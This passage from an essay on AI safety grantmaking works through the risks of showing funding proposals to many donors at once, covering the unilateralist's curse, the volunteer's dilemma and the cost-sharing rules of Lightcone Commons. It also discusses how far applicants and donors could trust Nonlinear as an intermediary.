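More donors would not necessarily make the field's income more secure. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth tied to AI. So do the employees of AI companies, who are among the most likely new donors. If AI shares crashed, many of these donors could become poorer at the same time.

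## What can go wrong when many donors see the same proposal

The more donors see a proposal, the more likely one of them is to fund it, whether it is good or harmful. Donors who know that dozens of others have the same proposal may also leave the cost to someone else. Both donors and applicants have to trust whoever runs the database. People raised all three problems in comments on the Network in 2023.

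### Harmful projects

Under Woods's Facebook post, Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, agreed that even the best funders make mistakes. But Zabel wrote that if people with a harmful project apply to enough funders, someone will eventually fund it. In the comments copied into *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Zabel added that a substantial fraction of rejected longtermist applications, though far from all, seemed "harmful in expectation", meaning that after weighing the possible outcomes by their likelihood, Zabel expected those projects to do more harm than good.

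One commenter under the transcript described two ways a project meant to make AI safer could do harm. It might look successful without reducing the worst risks, and so make AI products easier to sell. Or a vague campaign to slow AI down might create opposition that hurts better campaigns later. Another commenter thought so little time was left that funders should lower their bar and worry less about such harm.

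*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the general problem, in which the members of a group all want to do good and can each act alone. Some members overestimate the value of an action and others underestimate it, and the action goes ahead if even one rates it highly enough. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

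If each of *n* donors independently has a chance *p* of funding a project, the chance that all of them decline is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As an invented example, suppose each donor has a 10% chance of funding a good project and a 2% chance of funding a harmful one.

| Donors | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
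| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 2.1 |
| 100 | over 99% | 87% | 1.2 |

With 30 donors instead of one, a good project's chance of being funded rises by 86 percentage points and a harmful project's by 43. Good projects gain more, but the donors as a group are much worse than a single donor at telling the two apart.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many applications are harmful and how harmful they are. If 25 out of 100 are harmful, going from one donor to 30 adds about 64 good projects and 11 harmful ones. The change is harmful overall only if the average harmful project does more than about six times as much harm as the average good project does good. If half of the applications are harmful, that threshold falls to about two times. People turned down by the large grantmakers have the most reason to apply elsewhere, so the Network may well have received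 a larger share of harmful proposals than Open Philanthropy did.

These figures assume that donors judge independently. If all 30 always agreed, they would act like one donor, and the chances would stay at 10% and 2%. If they split into five groups, each following a different adviser, they would act like five donors. The independence that Woods hoped for therefore makes both good and harmful projects more likely to be funded.

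The 2% is also an average. A project whose danger only a specialist would notice might appeal to half the donors, and if five donors judged it independently, it would have a 97% chance of getting money.

### Woods's replies

Woods answered on Facebook and in the comments on Nonlinear's launch post. She argued that the donors were already giving money away, so the Network only gave them more and better options. She added that large grantmakers could overlook dangers too, and that a wider group might notice some of these or show that other concerns were false alarms. If donors funded a bad idea, she said, people would criticize it harshly on the EA Forum. Woods was "far more worried about the bureaucrat's curse" and complained that people in effective altruism often give up after a single rejection.

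Her first point holds for donors who would otherwise have funded equally risky projects. But without the Network, donors who had trouble finding projects might have given to an established charity or saved their money for later, so the Network could lead them to make harmful grants. Criticism on the forum usually comes after a grant, when some of the damage may already have happened. One commenter also doubted that small projects would attract any criticism, and worried that many poor ones could together do harm.

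Two people in the Facebook discussion objected to Zabel's argument. One had come to distrust it because people seemed to use it to concentrate decisions in a small group without a strong enough track record. The other pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI, which this commenter considered dangerous, and wanted to tell donors about the risks and trust them to decide. These are reasons to doubt Open Philanthropy as a gatekeeper, but they don't affect the arithmetic, which is the same whoever the donors are.

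*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also supports Woods's side with a historical argument. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. The same could be true of AI safety funding. If the large grantmakers were turning down too many good projects, as Woods believed, some independent giving would help even if it led to a few bad grants.

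### Warning other donors

Woods's main safeguard was discussion among donors. If many of them thought a project was harmful, the others could read their comments. At the time, funders rarely knew what others thought of an application, and Woods suggested that the discussion might even lead to fewer harmful grants.

Several commenters doubted that donors would share their criticisms. Criticism is often personal, as when a donor thinks the idea is good but doesn't trust the applicant. With dozens of readers, someone might pass the criticism on to the applicant. A donor who warns others gains nothing and may make an enemy.

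Grantmakers also often stop looking before they know whether a project is harmful. On the ARM Fund's scale from −5 to +5, for example, a grantmaker might conclude after an hour that a project deserves a score between −2 and +2. The threshold for funding is at least 2.5, so the grantmaker can reject the project without knowing whether it is harmful. Finding out would take time away from grants the fund might make. One commenter noted that it is much easier to be confident that about a quarter of all applications are harmful than that a particular one is. Zabel could therefore be right about rejected applications in general even if the Network's donors rarely saw a warning about any of them.

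Discussion can also lead donors to reject good projects. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one person can spoil an action. If each of 30 donors had a 2% chance of wrongly denouncing a good project, 45% of good projects would receive at least one such comment, and donors who withdrew at the first warning would not fund them.

The commenters suggested three alternatives. One was a query service run by a trusted third party that knew which proposals funders had rejected. A cautious donor could ask about a project, and the service would put them in touch with the funders who had turned it down. This would protect cautious donors without sending every proposal to reckless ones, but reckless donors would have no reason to use it.

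Another was a screening panel of three randomly chosen evaluators, who would withhold a proposal from donors if all three thought it harmful. The person who suggested this added that a two-to-one split could go to a second panel. If 90% of possible evaluators considered a project harmful, the first panel would block it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so about a quarter of such projects would get past it. If only half considered a project harmful, the panel would block it 12.5% of the time.

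The same commenter proposed that donors anonymously rate each application they evaluated as probably beneficial or probably harmful, or decline to give an opinion. The organiser would remove an application once a majority of the whole group seemed likely to think it harmful. Donors would not have to write or sign a criticism. But a donor willing to fund a harmful project might read the application before enough ratings had come in to remove it.

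Donors can also protect themselves without any new system by requiring a stronger case for a project when more people could fund it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated thresholds for a simple model in which the projects' true values and the donors' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two donors, each should fund a project only if they estimate its value to be above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. A donor who is the only one of 30 to like a project should consider whether the other 29 noticed something they missed.

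### Waiting for someone else to pay

A commenter on the EA Forum worried about the opposite outcome, a funder bystander effect in which nobody funds a good project. Donors might think that plenty of others had seen the proposal and save their money for people who had applied only to them. That choice can be sensible for one donor, but if every donor makes it, the project gets no money.

Economists model this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* donors can pay a cost *c* to fund a project, and if at least one does, every donor gains a larger benefit *b*. For a donor who wants to do good, *c* is the good the money could have done elsewhere, and *b* is the value they place on the project going ahead.

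*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) gives the standard solution. A donor who pays gets the benefit *b* minus the cost *c*. A donor who waits gets *b*, but only if another donor pays. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. If each of the *n* donors waits with probability *q*, then *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody pays is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

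If the cost is half the benefit, two donors each pay with a probability of 50%, and there is a 25% chance that the project gets no money. With 50 donors, each pays with a probability of only 1.4%, and the chance that the project gets no money rises to about 49%.

The model assumes that one donor can cover the whole cost, that all donors value the project equally and do not care who pays, and that they decide at the same moment without talking to each other. The Network's donors could talk to each other or ask Nonlinear to coordinate, and they did not have to decide at the same moment, so the model exaggerates their problem.

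Experimental results are also less gloomy. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) describes this as the typical result. Goeree and colleagues explain it by assuming that people's choices are partly random. In a large group, a small increase in each person's chance of volunteering makes a big difference. If each of 50 donors paid with a probability of 5% instead of 1.4%, the chance that nobody paid would fall from about 49% to about 8%. The commenter was probably right that each donor would be less inclined to give, but applicants wouldn't necessarily do worse overall.

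Sharing the cost also helps. In Weesie and Franzen's version of the game, everyone who volunteers pays an equal part, so a donor who steps forward no longer risks paying the full price alongside others whose money was not needed. Their formula gives these results when the cost is half the benefit:

| Donors | Nobody pays, if each volunteer pays in full | Nobody pays, if volunteers split the cost |
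|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 46% | 25% |
| 50 | 49% | 28% |

Weesie and Franzen tested the idea with a questionnaire sent to students in Berne. The answers did not match the predicted numbers well, but the students were more willing to volunteer when they could share the cost.

### How Lightcone Commons splits costs

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Like the Network, Lightcone Commons shows applications to many funders, who keep control of their own money. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants.

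Funders rank the projects they want to support and state how much they would give to each. When several want the same project, the software divides the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000.

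Funders can see what each of them would pay before they commit. If one changes a budget or priority at the end, the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. A funder who then fails to pay within two months may not take part again. Funders therefore do not have to guess whether someone else will pay, but they could still understate their interest in a project and hope that others will cover it. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, thinks people can game the system somewhat, but that it would be obvious if they did (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

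The platform also recruits evaluators, who rank projects and can explain their rankings. Funders may choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or do both. Habryka advises funders to set aside about 50 hours if they choose projects directly, or about ten if they only choose which evaluators to trust. Evaluators receive 2% of the money funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%, so a $100,000 grant carries $5,000 in fees.

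Some of these arrangements address the commenters' worries about criticism. Evaluators are paid, can use a pseudonym and can limit who reads their assessments, which applicants do not see. Staff also give each application initial ratings of one to five stars. But no funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make, so a harmful project still needs only one willing funder. Some people on the platform can also make quick grants on their own from a budget a funder gives them, and that funder decides how much checking the grants need.

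If many funders follow the same few evaluators, the risk from a single reckless donor falls, but the funders lose their independence. Mowshowitz worries that organisations that give out other people's money make "correlated mistakes". A few popular evaluators could cause the same problem, though funders can bring in their own evaluators. The evaluators' pay also depends on how much money funders entrust to them rather than on how well the projects turn out.

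### Trusting Nonlinear

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether to trust Nonlinear with the Network. A person who had volunteered for the organisation in 2021 vouched for the team. The reader who asked for a tool that Nonlinear could not interfere with was unsure whether the accusations against it were credible, but did not want an application to depend on whether they were. This reader argued that, after FTX, applicants could learn nothing from a promise that a scheme was not a scam, since a fraudster would promise the same. Nonlinear answered that it was only making introductions. This was more reassuring about money than about information, because applicants still had to trust Nonlinear with whatever they wrote.

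In September 2023, after the first round's deadline, Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which reported complaints by former employees about their treatment. Nonlinear disputed the allegations that December in *Nonlinear's Evidence*, calling many of them false or misleading. Applicants and donors in the 2023 round signed up before either post appeared, so only people joining a later round could take them into account.

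Donors can limit how much they rely on an intermediary. When the EA Infrastructure Fund gave $73,000 to a project Nonlinear was incubating, it paid the project's company directly and required a contract setting out each side's role, according to the fund's later forum comment. A donor who found a project through the Network could also pay the applicant and check their references without going through Nonlinear.

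Lightcone Commons partly matches the tool that the LessWrong reader wanted. Habryka published the rule for dividing costs and plans to release the code so others can run their own copy. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists for applicants the groups that can see their applications by default: funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants. But Habryka still speaks to each funder before admitting them, selects most evaluators and could remove a funder if a round became stuck.

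Some of that power is hard to give up, because an operator who could not interfere with who applied to whom also could not hold back a dangerous proposal or keep out a donor who wanted to misuse applicants' information. The reader's tool would have protected applicants from Nonlinear but made Zabel's problem harder to solve.
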